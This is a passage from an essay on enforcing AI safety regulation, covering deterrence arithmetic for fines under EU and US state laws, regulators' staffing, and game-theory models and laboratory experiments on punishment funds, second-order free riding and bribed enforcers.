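Lawsuits and penalties take a long time to resolve. California sued Johnson & Johnson in 2016 for misleading patients and doctors about pelvic mesh implants, and the state's Court of Appeal upheld a penalty of about $302 million in 2022 (*People v. Johnson & Johnson*). A public nuisance case over lead paint, *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products*, began in 2000 and ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019. Private cases can end sooner if the parties settle. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI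 in October 2024 over her son's suicide, a judge let the main claims proceed in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

The EU once planned to make such cases easier. The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A revised Product Liability Directive will fill part of the gap when it begins to apply to newly marketed products on 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and has its own rules on disclosure and presumptions. But only individuals can claim under it, so it would not help a company in Hugging Face's position.

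### How large a fine has to be

The test from the previous section applies to fines as well: the fine multiplied by the probability of paying it must exceed the cost of care. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, the EU's maximum of 3% is $1.5 billion. Suppose that it could save $500 million by skipping a precaution. If the chance of detection is 40%, the expected fine is

0.4 × $1.5 billion = $600 million

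and the developer takes the precaution. If the chance is 30%, the expected fine is

0.3 × $1.5 billion = $450 million

and it does not. The two sides balance at one in three.

That calculation assumes the developer keeps the $500 million it saved even if the Commission catches it. If the Commission could also force it to take the precaution late, at the same cost, a 25% chance of detection would be enough to deter it. An order to withdraw the model might cost the developer more than any fine.

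Other assumptions make the fine look like a stronger deterrent than it is. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and need not impose the maximum. A fine of 1% of turnover would be $500 million, the same as the cost of the precaution, so a developer certain to be caught would still break even by skipping it. The maximum also depends on turnover in the preceding financial year. If this developer had doubled in size from $25 billion the year before, the maximum would be $750 million, and the chance of detection would have to exceed two in three for the fine to deter it.

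The state maximums fail the same test. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2% of the saving, so it would not deter the developer even if detection were certain. At a 40% chance of detection, the expected fine is at most $400,000. Restoring the $10 million maximum that legislators removed would raise the limit to 2% of the saving.

Combining the three states' penalties does not change much. From 2028, one broken promise could violate all three laws, for total fines of $3 million the first time and up to $7 million each time after that. The fines would reach $500 million only if the developer committed 72 such violations and every one was detected and punished at the maximum. A court might count each skipped test as a separate violation, but ten skipped tests would still cost only $66 million.

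These fines could work well for cheaper duties. If preparing a report takes $50,000 of staff time, a $1 million fine makes it worth preparing as long as the chance of detection is above 5%. But a $1 million fine would not persuade a developer to report an embarrassing incident if it expected the news to cost it $100 million in sales or to give plaintiffs their best evidence.

Older consumer law may be the larger threat. California's general statute on unfair competition allows up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count each misleading communication as a violation. In the Johnson & Johnson case, the courts set the penalty at $1,250 per violation. At $2,500, 600,000 violations would come to $1.5 billion, as much as the European maximum in the example. A chatbot company that made a false safety claim to millions of users could in theory owe far more, although judges have discretion over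 both the count and the amount. Because these penalties target misleading statements, a developer might respond by saying less about safety instead of improving it.

Developers may also doubt that the state laws will last. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 announced a federal task force to challenge state AI laws (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A developer that expects a court to strike down a law will discount an already small fine by the chance of that happening.

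### Finding the violation

In the European example, the outcome depends on whether the chance of detection is 30% or 40%, which depends largely on the staff the Commission hired before the violation. Detecting the Hugging Face hack didn't require an inspector, but to discover that a developer ran a weak version of a promised test, someone must read the test, understand what a strong version would look like, and know which questions to ask. A government that starts recruiting such people after it suspects a violation will probably be too late, because the developer may have released the next model by then.

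Deterrence depends on both inspectors and large fines. Fifty specialist inspectors at $300,000 each would cost $15 million a year. If they raised the chance of detection from 30% to 40%, the expected fine would rise by $150 million, enough to make the $500 million precaution cheaper than risking the fine. The same inspectors would add little deterrence under California's maximum fine, since even perfect detection would leave the expected fine at $1 million.

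SB 53 has few such mechanisms. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the law gives the state no systematic way to verify compliance, and predicts that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Whistleblowers can be excellent sources because they know which tests their colleagues skipped. California and Illinois forbid retaliation against employees who work on serious safety risks, although California's legislators removed contractors from the protection. New York's Act has no section on whistleblowers, but the state's attorney general has a portal for tech workers' tips.

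Bonta has also been building an enforcement team. In February he announced an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program" with investigators and legal staff, according to Don Ho's blog post *California Just Built an AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The announcement came during an investigation of Elon Musk's company xAI over sexual images that its chatbot Grok had generated without the subjects' consent.

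New York is building its enforcement staff almost from nothing, and will need scientists and engineers as well as lawyers. Spangler reports that on 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the Act takes effect, Governor Kathy Hochul announced Marc Gilman as the first full-time employee of the state's oversight office, known as DIGIT. Gilman is a technology lawyer who previously ran compliance at an AI security company. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit under Cristy Phillips, formerly a special counsel in her office, and said hiring was under way, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

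New York can fund enforcement from its charge on large developers. If ten developers split a $20 million annual budget equally, each would pay $2 million a year, twice the maximum fine for a first violation. Illinois will charge its developers in the same way to fund its emergency management agency's work on the state's law.

The EU's AI Office is larger. In May 2024, the Commission planned for it to have more than 140 staff, including technology specialists, lawyers and economists. But only one of the office's five units is dedicated to AI safety. The others do work such as promoting innovation and supporting robotics, so the headcount overstates how many people could examine a frontier model.

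Governments also have to compete with developers for a small group of experts. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, Michael Chen has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, while Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has gone to Anthropic and Dean Ball to OpenAI.

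## How a punishment fund works in game theory

Every firm would rather have its competitors pay for the inspectors who monitor them all. Game theorists studying this problem ask when self-interested players will maintain a fund for punishing free riders. The standard model comes from Sigmund and colleagues, who trace the idea to a 1986 experiment by the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi. Its players decided whether to pay for punishment before deciding whether to contribute to the common good. Some small communities similarly hire someone to guard a shared meadow, irrigation system or fishing ground.

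### The players and how they learn

The model has a population of 100 players. Five of them at a time, chosen at random, get the chance to join a project. The project is a public goods game that triples each contribution of 1 and divides it among the other participants. Each player follows one of five strategies:

- A *contributor* pays 1 into the project and nothing towards punishment.
- A *free rider* takes part but pays nothing.
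- A *non-participant* stays out and earns 1, whatever the others do.
- A *fund payer* pays 1 into the project and, before it starts, 0.7 into a punishment fund. Each fund payer in a group adds 0.7 to the fine on every free rider there.
- A *peer punisher* pays 1 into the project and afterwards spends 0.7 on each free rider in the group, which costs that free rider 0.7.

If only one player wants to take part, the project does not go ahead and that player also earns 1.

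The players do not plan ahead. Now and then, one of them compares its average earnings with those of another player picked at random, and may copy that player's strategy. If the other player earns *d* more, the probability of copying is

1 / (1 + e^(−*s* × *d*))

where *s* measures how much attention players pay to earnings. When the other player earns 0.7 more, the probability is 67% if *s* is 1 and 99.9% if *s* is 10. About one time in a thousand, a player switches to a random strategy instead. These random switches matter because imitation alone could never bring back a strategy that had died out.

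### Who gains by leaving the fund

When all five members of a group pay into the fund, each receives 3 from the others' contributions, pays 1 into the project and pays 0.7 into the fund:

3 − 1 − 0.7 = 1.3

That is better than the 1 they would earn by staying out. Now suppose that the fifth player free-rides. It still receives 3, but each of the four fund payers adds 0.7 to its fine:

3 − (4 × 0.7) = 0.2

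So free riding does not pay when everyone else supports the fund. But the fifth player has a better way to cheat, which is to contribute to the project and skip the fund:

3 − 1 = 2

Nobody fines this player, because it has obeyed the main rule. It earns 0.7 more than the fund payers, so other players copy it until the fund runs out of money and free riding is profitable again. This is the second-order free-rider problem. Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017) report in *Statistical physics of human cooperation* that it is widely believed to be among the biggest obstacles to stable punishment.

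The remedy in the model is to fine non-payers as heavily as free riders. The player who skipped the fund then earns

3 − 1 − (4 × 0.7) = −0.8

and nobody wants to copy it. The fine could be much smaller. Skipping the fund saves 0.7, so any fine above 0.7 would make it a losing choice once everyone else is paying. Making the fund cheaper is no substitute. Even if the fee were 0.01, a player who skipped it without being fined would earn 0.01 more than the rest, and the fund would unravel in the same way, though more slowly if players paid little attention to small differences.

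Under peer punishment, somebody must punish those who refuse to punish free riders, then those who refuse to punish the refusers, and so on without end. A punishment fund avoids this regress because a single payment covers the fines on both free riders and those who don't pay into the fund, which leaves no further duty to shirk. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, note that this depends on a central authority that, once it exists, controls all the punishment.

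### Why non-payers stay visible

Five peer punishers earn 2 each, because they have nobody to punish. A contributor who joins them also earns 2 and behaves as they do. As long as nobody free-rides, the others cannot tell whether this player would punish a free rider, so they cannot penalise unwillingness to punish. The number of peer punishers then drifts by chance. If it falls low enough, free riders can return and face little punishment. Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of sanctioning systems and opting out of games of life*, observe that a few remaining free riders would help, because punishing them would show who the punishers are.

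A fund does not need such occasions, because a missing payment is visible before the project begins. The table shows the earnings of one player who joins four others.

| Strategy of the fifth player | With four fund payers who fine only free riders | With four fund payers who also fine non-payers | With four peer punishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund payer | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Contributor | 2 | −0.8 | 2 |
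| Peer punisher | 2 | −0.8 | 2 |
| Free rider | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Non-participant | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under a fund that fines non-payers, peer punishers lose as much as ordinary contributors, since they have not paid in either.

### What happens in the long run

Sigmund and colleagues solved the model exactly for the case in which players always copy a higher earner and random switches are very rare. The population then spends nearly all its time in states where everybody follows the same strategy. For a population of 100, their formulas give the following shares of time in each of these states.

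| Punishment available | All contributors | All free riders | All non-participants | All fund payers | All peer punishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund, without fines for non-payers | 28.6% | 28.6% | 28.6% | 14.3% | – |
| Fund, with fines for non-payers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Peer punishment, with or without second-order punishment | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.9% | – | 94.4% |
| Both kinds, without fines for non-payers | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 94.7% |
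| Both kinds, with fines for non-payers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

If nobody fines players who don't pay into the fund, the population cycles between strategies. Free riders earn more than contributors and replace them. Once everyone free-rides, everyone earns nothing, so players do better by staying out and earning 1. In a population of non-participants, two contributors who happen to meet earn 2 each and two fund payers earn 1.3 each, so either strategy can spread. If the fund payers spread, contributors who skip the fund soon replace them, and free riders follow. If non-payers are fined, the cycle stops once fund payers have taken over, because no other strategy then earns more.

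Peer punishers do well without second-order punishment. A contributor among them has no advantage and takes over the population only by luck, with a probability of one in 100. Allowing peer punishers to fine contributors who don't punish makes no difference when random switches are rare. Peer punishers could identify these contributors only if free riders were also present, and in the limiting case of rare switches the population never contains more than two strategies at a time.

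A fund with second-order punishment, which fines players who don't pay into it, also holds up better when players sometimes choose strategies at random. In the simulations, peer punishment without second-order punishment breaks down when about one update in 100 is random. The fund with these fines still works at a much higher rate of random updates.

### Starting a fund and keeping it

All these results assume that players can stay out of the project. In a compulsory version, free riders take over the population no matter which kind of punishment is available. This result concerns how a fund could arise from general free riding, so it is not necessarily bad news for compulsory regulation.

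A fund payer spends 1.7 more than a free rider, while a free rider loses 0.7 for every fund payer in its group, so paying is better only if at least three of the other four members pay. In a population of 100 containing only fund payers and free riders, the fund payers earn more once there are 62 of them. A lone fund payer among 99 free riders loses 1.7 each time, and nobody copies it. Support for the fund can grow from one player to 62 only if players can stay out of the project. They would then eventually abandon it, and a few fund payers could start afresh among the non-participants.

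But suppose that all 100 players already pay, and that non-payers face fines. A player who stopped contributing altogether would earn 0.2 instead of 1.3, and one who skipped only the fund would earn −0.8. Nobody gains by changing, so universal payment is an equilibrium in the compulsory game too. Sasaki and colleagues confirm this in a similar model with a very large population. In their compulsory game, either everyone ends up paying into the fund or everyone ends up free riding, depending on how many pay at the start. They also find that universal payment is unstable if non-payers escape punishment.

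An equilibrium that survives occasional mistakes may not last when players often switch strategies at random. In simulations by Sigmund and colleagues where participation is compulsory, frequent random switching can move a population from free riding to universal payment, but the population cannot stay there.

The result for the compulsory case is less discouraging for a legislature than it looks, because a legislature can require every firm to start paying on the same date instead of winning over supporters one at a time. It still needs to penalise firms that don't pay.

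### The price of stability

A population of fund payers is stable, but each member earns 1.3, compared with 2 in a population of peer punishers, who pay to punish only when somebody misbehaves. Sigmund and colleagues describe this as trading efficiency for stability.

Peer punishment is less stable than the fund, but it gives players a higher average income, even counting the periods when cooperation collapses. With both kinds of punishment available and no fines for non-payers, the shares in the table give an average income of about 1.95. Introducing fines for non-payers leads players to adopt the fund and cuts the average to 1.3.

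The answer could change if a collapse also hurt people who have no influence on the game. Under peer punishment, all players free ride at once about 1.9% of the time. If they also harmed outsiders in those periods, the fund would be worth its cost to society as a whole once that harm exceeded about 35 per player, a large amount in a game where full cooperation earns each player 2. The case for paying in advance is therefore strongest where even a short breakdown would be disastrous.

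Whether the fund is justified also depends on the fee. The fee and the fine are separate numbers in the model, and a fee of 0.7 is high, at 70% of the contribution to the project. If a fee of 0.1 could support the same fines, fund payers would earn 1.9, and the harm to outsiders would need to exceed only about 2.7 for each player. A lower fee would therefore make the fund much easier to justify, though no more stable.

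### Players with neighbours

In the basic model, any player may meet any other. In *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment* (Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc, 2011), players instead occupy the squares of a large grid, play in overlapping groups of five with their immediate neighbours, and copy only those neighbours. Participation is compulsory, and nobody is fined for not paying into the fund. Under these conditions, the fund would fail in the basic model, but it can survive on the grid because the players who pay into it form clusters and mostly benefit one another.

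Fund payers rarely occupy the whole grid. For many combinations of fee and fine, fund payers, contributors and free riders displace one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Fund payers displace free riders, free riders displace contributors, and contributors displace fund payers.

This can make heavier fines counterproductive. When the project only doubles contributions and the fee is very low, raising the fine from zero helps the fund payers until they occupy the whole grid. Raising it further leaves the free riders too weak to limit the contributors, who then displace fund payers in growing numbers as the fine rises. This happens because the fine punishes free riding but not skipping the fund.

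Perc (2012), in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, adds fines for players who don't pay into the fund and tracks whether the fund's income covers its spending. Each punishment costs the fund as much as it costs the offender. Perc finds that the fund can be solvent only if players who contribute to the public good but don't pay into the fund disappear completely, though up to half of the players can be free riders. For example, if half of the players pay 1 each and it costs 1 to punish each of the others, the fund's income equals its spending.

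The outcome depends on whether the fine for not paying into the fund is larger than the fee. In one set of simulations, the fee was 1 and non-payers faced half the fine for free riding. Non-payers eliminated the fund payers when the full fine was 1.99, which made their loss slightly smaller than the fee, but the fund payers eliminated the non-payers when it was 2.01. The stability condition in the model by Sasaki and colleagues has the same form. New York's charge on large AI developers would fail this test if DWT is right that a developer that does not pay owes only the original sum.

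Perc's results seem to conflict with the earlier grid model, in which the fund survives without fining non-payers. The difference lies mainly in what punishment costs. In the earlier model, a single fund payer can impose the full fine on every free rider in its group. In Perc's, the fund has to cover the cost of every punishment across the whole population. Perc's assumption is more realistic for an enforcer with salaries to pay, though one that kept the fines it collected could stay solvent more easily. Perc also concedes that the sudden switch between 1.99 and 2.01 results from a simplification, and that fund payers and non-payers coexist in real life.

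A fund may also have to compete with people who punish on their own. *Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games* (Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó, 2011) puts both kinds of punisher on the grid, again without fines for non-payers. When both kinds pay the same amount per punishment, peer punishers drive out the fund payers, because peer punishers pay nothing where there is nobody to punish. If peer punishment is cheaper and milder, fund payers sometimes survive.

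In some cases, competition between the two kinds of punisher lets the free riders win. A large enough cluster of fund payers can push the free riders back, but a single peer punisher or contributor inside the cluster earns more than its neighbours, so its strategy spreads. The free riders then replace these successors, whose punishment is too weak to stop them, and fill the whole grid. Sigmund and colleagues remark that sanctioning institutions have usually forbidden people to take the law into their own hands. One possible reason, suggested by the grid model, is that private punishers who do not pay for the public system can undermine it.

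### Finding the first supporters

In a very large population, the option of staying out is no longer enough to start a fund. Sasaki and colleagues show that in such a population contributors, free riders and non-participants rise and fall in turn, but none dies out. A few fund payers in this mixture earn the contributors' average payoff minus the fee, so they disappear. In the small population described earlier, fund payers had a chance because the contributors sometimes died out.

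Their solution is a second fund, which pays rewards. Some players contribute to it voluntarily and an outside source tops it up, as when a donor matches gifts to a charity. Everyone who contributes to the project receives a share, and those who also pay into the punishment fund receive a larger one. The rewards draw players away from free riding. Players who pay into the punishment fund then earn more than those who finance the rewards, because their share is larger, and gradually replace them. Eventually everyone pays into the punishment fund and no one finances the rewards, which are no longer needed. This works whether or not participation is compulsory.

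Sasaki and colleagues compare the reward fund to subsidies for green cars that expire after a set period. The comparison is apt, but part of the money comes from outside the game, so the model solves the problem of who pays for enforcement only if some outsider is willing to help. Rewards also do not replace penalties, because if non-payers go unpunished, support for the fund rises for a while and then collapses.

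The 2014 paper by Sasaki and colleagues raises a more philosophical difficulty. Punishing people for not paying into a fund seems fair only if they already accept a duty to pay, but in these models the fund itself creates the duty. The paper suggests that a common reasoning error might help a community escape this circle. People who believe that wrongdoers get punished tend to infer that anyone punished must have done wrong. If the founders of a fund punish someone who has not paid, before any rule requires payment, onlookers may conclude that the rule already existed.

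This pre-emptive punishment works best on an outcast who cannot retaliate, and the authors accept that the victim is innocent. They offer the idea as a conjecture about how norms begin and do not solve a model of it. A modern state does not need such punishment because it already has the recognised power to tax, and can announce a charge before it penalises anyone for failing to pay.

### One large institution or many small ones

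Some common projects are worthless unless enough people contribute. *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons* (Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco, 2013) models this with climate agreements in mind. Players form groups of four, and at least three members must contribute or the group risks losing everything it has left. If each member starts with 100, contributing costs 10, paying into a punishment fund costs another 3, and the fine for free riding is 30.

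When the risk of disaster is 20%, a member whose contribution would remove that risk expects to keep 90 by contributing and 80 by refusing. At a risk of 50%, the figures are 90 and 50, so the incentive to contribute is much stronger. In both cases, a member who expects nobody else to contribute has no reason to do so.

The authors compare global and local institutions. A global institution can fine free riders anywhere once 25 of the 100 players pay for it. A local institution can fine free riders only in its own group, once one of the four members pays for it. The table gives the proportion of groups that met their target.

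| Risk of disaster if a group falls short | Global institution | Local institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05% | 56.6% |
| 50% | 95.3% | 97.6% |

At the higher risk, most groups succeed even without an institution. At the lower risk, the global institution does not last. Once it has driven out the free riders, its supporters can each save 3 by no longer paying, and when fewer than 25 remain, it loses its power in every group at once. Free riding then returns and lasts a long time. Local institutions also lose supporters, but some groups still have one when others do not, which is enough to keep free riders from taking over.

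This is a good argument against relying on a single voluntary institution, but a weaker one against a single institution that can enforce payment, because neither kind of institution in the model fines non-payers. The authors acknowledge that both kinds are vulnerable to free riding, and the global one fails for this reason. The results might be quite different if the global institution could punish players who stopped paying.

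### What the model leaves out

Sigmund and colleagues call their model minimal and offer it as a proof of principle that self-interested players can create a sanctioning institution without orders from above. They accept that its dependence on voluntary participation limits where it applies. They also list features of real life that they left out:

- reputation, and players who cooperate only when it suits them;
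- repeated dealings between the same players;
- signals by which players could announce their intentions, and rules under which a fund starts only when enough of them have joined;
- penalties that increase with the seriousness or number of offences;
- punishment of people who did contribute, which some players inflict in experiments;
- how the players set up the fund, and who guards the guardians.

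Reputation and repeated dealings would probably help peer punishers relative to a fund, since players could remember who had punished free riders. A rule that nobody pays until enough players have signed up would help a fund, because its first supporters would no longer risk losing their money.

The most serious omission is the guardians, because the model treats the enforcer as a formula that always fines the right players, cannot be bribed and never charges more than the agreed fee. A real enforcer might raise the fee and keep the difference. Players who can stay out have some protection, because a fee above 1 would leave them with less than the 1 they could earn elsewhere. Players in the compulsory game have much less protection. If everyone else pays and the fines stay the same, a free rider earns 0.2, so the enforcer could raise the fee from 0.7 to almost 1.8 before anyone gained by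 free riding. The enforcer would then take nearly nine-tenths of what the players earn from cooperating, and the arrangement would still be stable.

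## What people choose in punishment-fund experiments

In the model, players keep paying into an expensive fund because leaving it would cost them more. Real people might leave anyway, because they resent the fee or hope that everyone will behave well without it. Several research teams have tested this with volunteers playing for money.

### Paying for the "police"

In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) tested the model most directly. They put 100 volunteers into groups of five. In each round a player could sit out and take €0.40, or join a project and decide whether to contribute €0.50. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 3.1 and divided the total equally among everyone who joined.

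Players could pay €0.50 to support the fund, called the "police" in the experiment, and each payment added €1 to the fine on every free rider. Peer punishers paid €0.50 per free rider to take €1 from each.

Eight of the groups had both options. For ten rounds, only free riders risked a fine. For the next 15, contributors who did not pay for punishment risked the same fine. On average, a majority of the group chose the fund in 87.5% of the last ten rounds, and peer punishment almost disappeared. The paper's test statistics are consistent with seven of the eight groups having such a majority in all ten rounds and the other group never having one.

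The paper's title uses "prefer", which is a strong word for this result, because a player who kept the €0.50 would lose €4 in fines if four others were paying. The first ten rounds are a better test of preference, because players could then refuse to pay for punishment at no risk. The model predicts that peer punishment will be more common under those conditions, but players used the fund slightly more. They used both kinds sparingly, so this is weak evidence of a real preference.

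Fining non-payers reduced free riding but made the players poorer. They earned about €0.51 a round, only 11 cents more than they would have earned by sitting out. If everyone had contributed and nobody had paid for punishment, they would have earned €1.05. Traulsen and colleagues deliberately made the fund expensive because a cheap one would not have shown whether people were choosing stability or money.

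### Moving between regimes

Zhang and colleagues let players choose which rules to play under. They divided 238 first-year students in Vienna into 18 groups of 12 to 14, which played for 50 rounds. Before each round, students chose a game with no punishment, one with peer punishment or one with a punishment fund, or they sat out and received half a unit of money. They then played only with those in their group who had made the same choice. In nine groups, the fund fined everyone in its game who had not paid into it. In the other nine, it fined only those who gave nothing to the common project.

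In both sets of groups, about 55% of students initially chose peer punishment and about a third chose the fund. By the last round, 63% chose the fund in groups where it fined students who did not pay into it, compared with 19% in groups without such fines. Six of the nine groups with the fines settled on the fund, meaning that a majority chose it in each of the last ten rounds, and the other three settled on peer punishment. Without the fines, no group settled on the fund, three settled on peer punishment and six never settled. Students who joined the fund's game paid into the fund in only 54 of 1,149 decisions without the fines, compared with 3,155 of 3,174 with them.

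If everyone cooperates, each player earns 2 units under peer punishment and 1.5 under the fund, which costs half a unit to join. In the groups where the fund fined non-payers, however, students earned an average of 1.49 units under peer punishment and 1.46 under the fund. In the peer punishment game, students chose to free-ride in about 16% of decisions and to punish in only 9%. Students who punished earned 0.78 units on average, while contributors who left punishment to others earned 1.77. The fund was therefore more stable, with almost no loss in average earnings.

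The students' behavior also largely matched the model's assumptions. When they changed strategy, about 71% of the time they moved to one that was earning more at that point. But they could see what every strategy had earned and had only 15 seconds to decide, less time than a company's lawyers would have. These conditions encouraged imitation.

### Voting for a rule that binds everyone

Neither experiment tested whether players wanted a fund to fine people who did not pay into it. In *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment*, Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014) asked 125 biology students in Kiel this question, again in groups of five. The project was the same as in the 2012 experiment, but the fund was cheaper because its members shared a mostly fixed cost. With fines for non-payers, a lone supporter paid €0.55 and five supporters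 paid €0.15 each.

Every group first tried the fund for ten rounds with these fines and ten rounds without. In the second half of this trial, the fines raised the share of players who contributed from 61% to 97%, and average earnings from €0.63 to €0.86 a round.

The students then chose a rule for the last 15 rounds. Fifteen groups held a secret ballot that bound every member for all 15 rounds, and 12 of those groups voted to fine non-payers. In the other ten groups, each student chose individually before every round and played only with those who had made the same choice. Eight of these ten groups began with a majority against the fines, although all ten had earned more with fines during the trial. Students who chose individually earned €0.64 a round, compared with €0.86 for those who voted.

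In questionnaires afterwards, students who had chosen individually suggested they had hoped everyone would play fair, so that nobody would need to pay for punishment. Only one of the 25 groups, one that had voted, managed this for all 15 rounds.

This is good evidence that people may avoid a strict regime when they sign up one by one, yet accept it when it binds everyone. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that voters took a longer view because their decision lasted 15 rounds, and that they accepted limits on themselves in return for limits on others. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the ballot differed from individual choice in both ways. A voluntary code that firms could not leave for several years might work nearly as well as a law if the length of the commitment is what matters, but it would not if people mainly want to be sure that others are bound too.

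Individual choices did improve with experience. The proportion choosing fines for non-payers rose from 20% in the first five rounds to 55% in the last five. In Vienna, too, students who moved individually took about 20 rounds to switch from peer punishment to the fund. Voluntary sign-up can therefore work if people have time to watch the alternatives fail, but learning this way is a poor option when one failure could be catastrophic.

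These experiments also made voluntary sign-up easier than it would be for companies. In Kiel, students who chose the strict regime shared the proceeds of their project only with one another. Even two of them would have earned €0.75 each if both paid and contributed, more than the average under individual choice. When firms join a strict safety code, competitors that stay out still get some of its benefits.

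Other votes have gone against punishment. *Endogenous Choice of Institutional Punishment Mechanisms to Promote Social Cooperation* (Botelho, Harrison and colleagues, 2019) found that people often used peer punishment when they had it, but a clear majority then voted for a game without it. In *The Hard Problem of Cooperation* (2012), groups of uncooperative people had the most to gain from strong punishment but tended not to vote for it. The Kiel ballot was narrower because both options included a fund that punished free riders. It shows that people will vote to make everyone pay for an existing enforcer, which is easier than persuading them to create one.

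The table compares what players earned. The Vienna figures leave out the three units that every student received at the start of each round.

| Experiment | If all contribute and nobody pays for punishment | If all contribute and pay into the fund | Actual average with fines for non-payers | Actual average under an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | €1.05 | €0.55 | €0.51 | €0.79 at best |
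| Zhang and colleagues | 2 units | 1.5 units | 1.46 units | 1.49 units, with peer punishment |
| Hilbe and colleagues | €1.05 | €0.90 | €0.86 | €0.63, with a fund that did not fine non-payers |

In all three experiments, a fund that fined non-payers came within about 7% of the most it could have delivered. The fee mostly determined whether players ended up richer or poorer than under the alternative.

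### Collecting the fees first

These funds never ran short of money, because even one supporter could pay to fine everyone else. Real enforcers can run short, so they have to choose whom to pursue. Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2017), in *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders*, studied that choice with groups of four Japanese students. Each student had 20 tokens to divide between a common project and a private account, and another nine that could go into the fund. The fund took everything from the worst offender, spending one token for each token it took, then moved to the next until its money ran out. A fund with 30 tokens could take 24 from one free rider and have six left for the next.

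In the first experiment, with 172 students, a fund that punished non-payers before free riders attracted more support and produced more cooperation than one that did the reverse. Punishing free riders first worked no better than ignoring non-payers, because it left little money to punish them. In the second experiment, with 116 students, each token paid for three tokens of punishment, and the order made no difference.

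This suggests that a new enforcement office with a small budget should enforce fee payment before it pursues expensive cases about firms' conduct. The argument is weaker for an agency that can draw on general taxation while it waits for fees. Punishing non-payers first did not make members richer either, because they kept paying into the fund after everyone had started to cooperate.

Ozono and colleagues also tried a fund that punished only people who didn't pay into it. Students paid reliably but still contributed little to the project. In an earlier experiment by the same team, one participant controlled the fund and could punish anyone. Some participants in this role punished only non-payers and kept the leftover money. A guaranteed income therefore gives an enforcer security but no reason to enforce the underlying rule.

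### Enforcers who take bribes

An enforcer can also sell leniency. Muthukrishna (2018), in *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions*, presents an experiment on this that he and three colleagues published in 2017. The 274 participants, all in Canada, played in groups of four to seven. In each round, the computer picked one player as leader and gave them a fixed amount of tax money to spend on punishment. In one version, players could also offer the leader some of their own points, and the leader could accept a player's offer, punish that player or do nothing.

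Contributions to the common project fell by 25% when bribery was possible. Leaders assigned three times as much punishing power per tax point were about twice as likely to accept bribes. In groups where the project's returns were low, stronger leaders raised contributions when bribery was impossible and lowered contributions when it was possible. Leaders gained at most 0.6 points from each point contributed to the project, so bribes from several players could easily be worth more to them.

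When players could see every bribe and every decision by the leader, contributions rose if the leader was strong or the project paid well, but stayed below their level without bribery. With a weak leader and a project that paid poorly, this transparency had no effect, and showing players only what the leader had contributed reduced contributions further. Muthukrishna suggests that in a corrupt setting, transparency lets people learn the going price of a bribe. The leader changed at random each round, so nobody could build a reputation for honesty, as the head of a permanent agency might.

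A later experiment suggests that bribery is less destructive if the enforcer's powers are limited. In *Cooperation, Bribery, and the Rule of Law*, Freidin, Schmelz and Fischbacher (2023) put 244 Argentine students into groups of three citizens and one official for 20 rounds. In some groups, the official could punish anyone, including citizens who had contributed everything they had to the project. In others, the official could take no more than a citizen had withheld, so full contributors could not be punished.

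Contributions were almost 40% lower where officials could both take bribes and punish anyone than where they could do neither. But when officials could not punish full contributors, the option of bribery did not significantly reduce average contributions. Citizens who offered bribes contributed less than people in groups without bribery, while those who did not offer bribes contributed more. Where officials could punish anyone, they could threaten honest citizens, who then had to pay bribes as well.

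Contributions fell slowly over the 20 rounds in both sets of groups with bribery but did not fall significantly in the others, so a longer game might have shown that bribery does harm even when the official's powers are limited. Still, limiting those powers clearly helped. A company that obeys the rules has little reason to bribe an inspector who can penalise only a proven breach, but it does have a reason to bribe an official who can delay any company's permit.

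Even an honest enforcer may do harm if its income depends on how much it punishes. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found that when outsiders were paid to punish, the people they punished later contributed less to others. They argue that the payment makes people doubt the punisher's motives. Groups did not notice the problem and rewarded severe punishment, which made them worse off. This is a reason to fund an enforcement office through a fixed budget rather than the fines it collects.

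### From students to firms and states

The fund experiments are stronger evidence about the direction of an effect than about its size. Players in a group influence one another, so the number of independent observations is closer to the number of groups than to the number of players. Traulsen and colleagues had only eight groups with both kinds of punishment. The experiments are also not fully independent of the theory. Traulsen helped devise the model and worked on two of the three main tests, and Sigmund worked on the third. The Japanese team had no such connection, and it also found that fining non-payers attracts support.

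Results can also change with details that seem minor. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) tested peer punishment in games with 7,100 people under 360 sets of conditions. On average, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had. Its effect on group earnings ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss, depending on the conditions. Whether players could talk to one another was the best predictor of this effect. The students in Vienna and Kiel could not talk, so their results may be a poor guide to an industry whose executives meet regularly.

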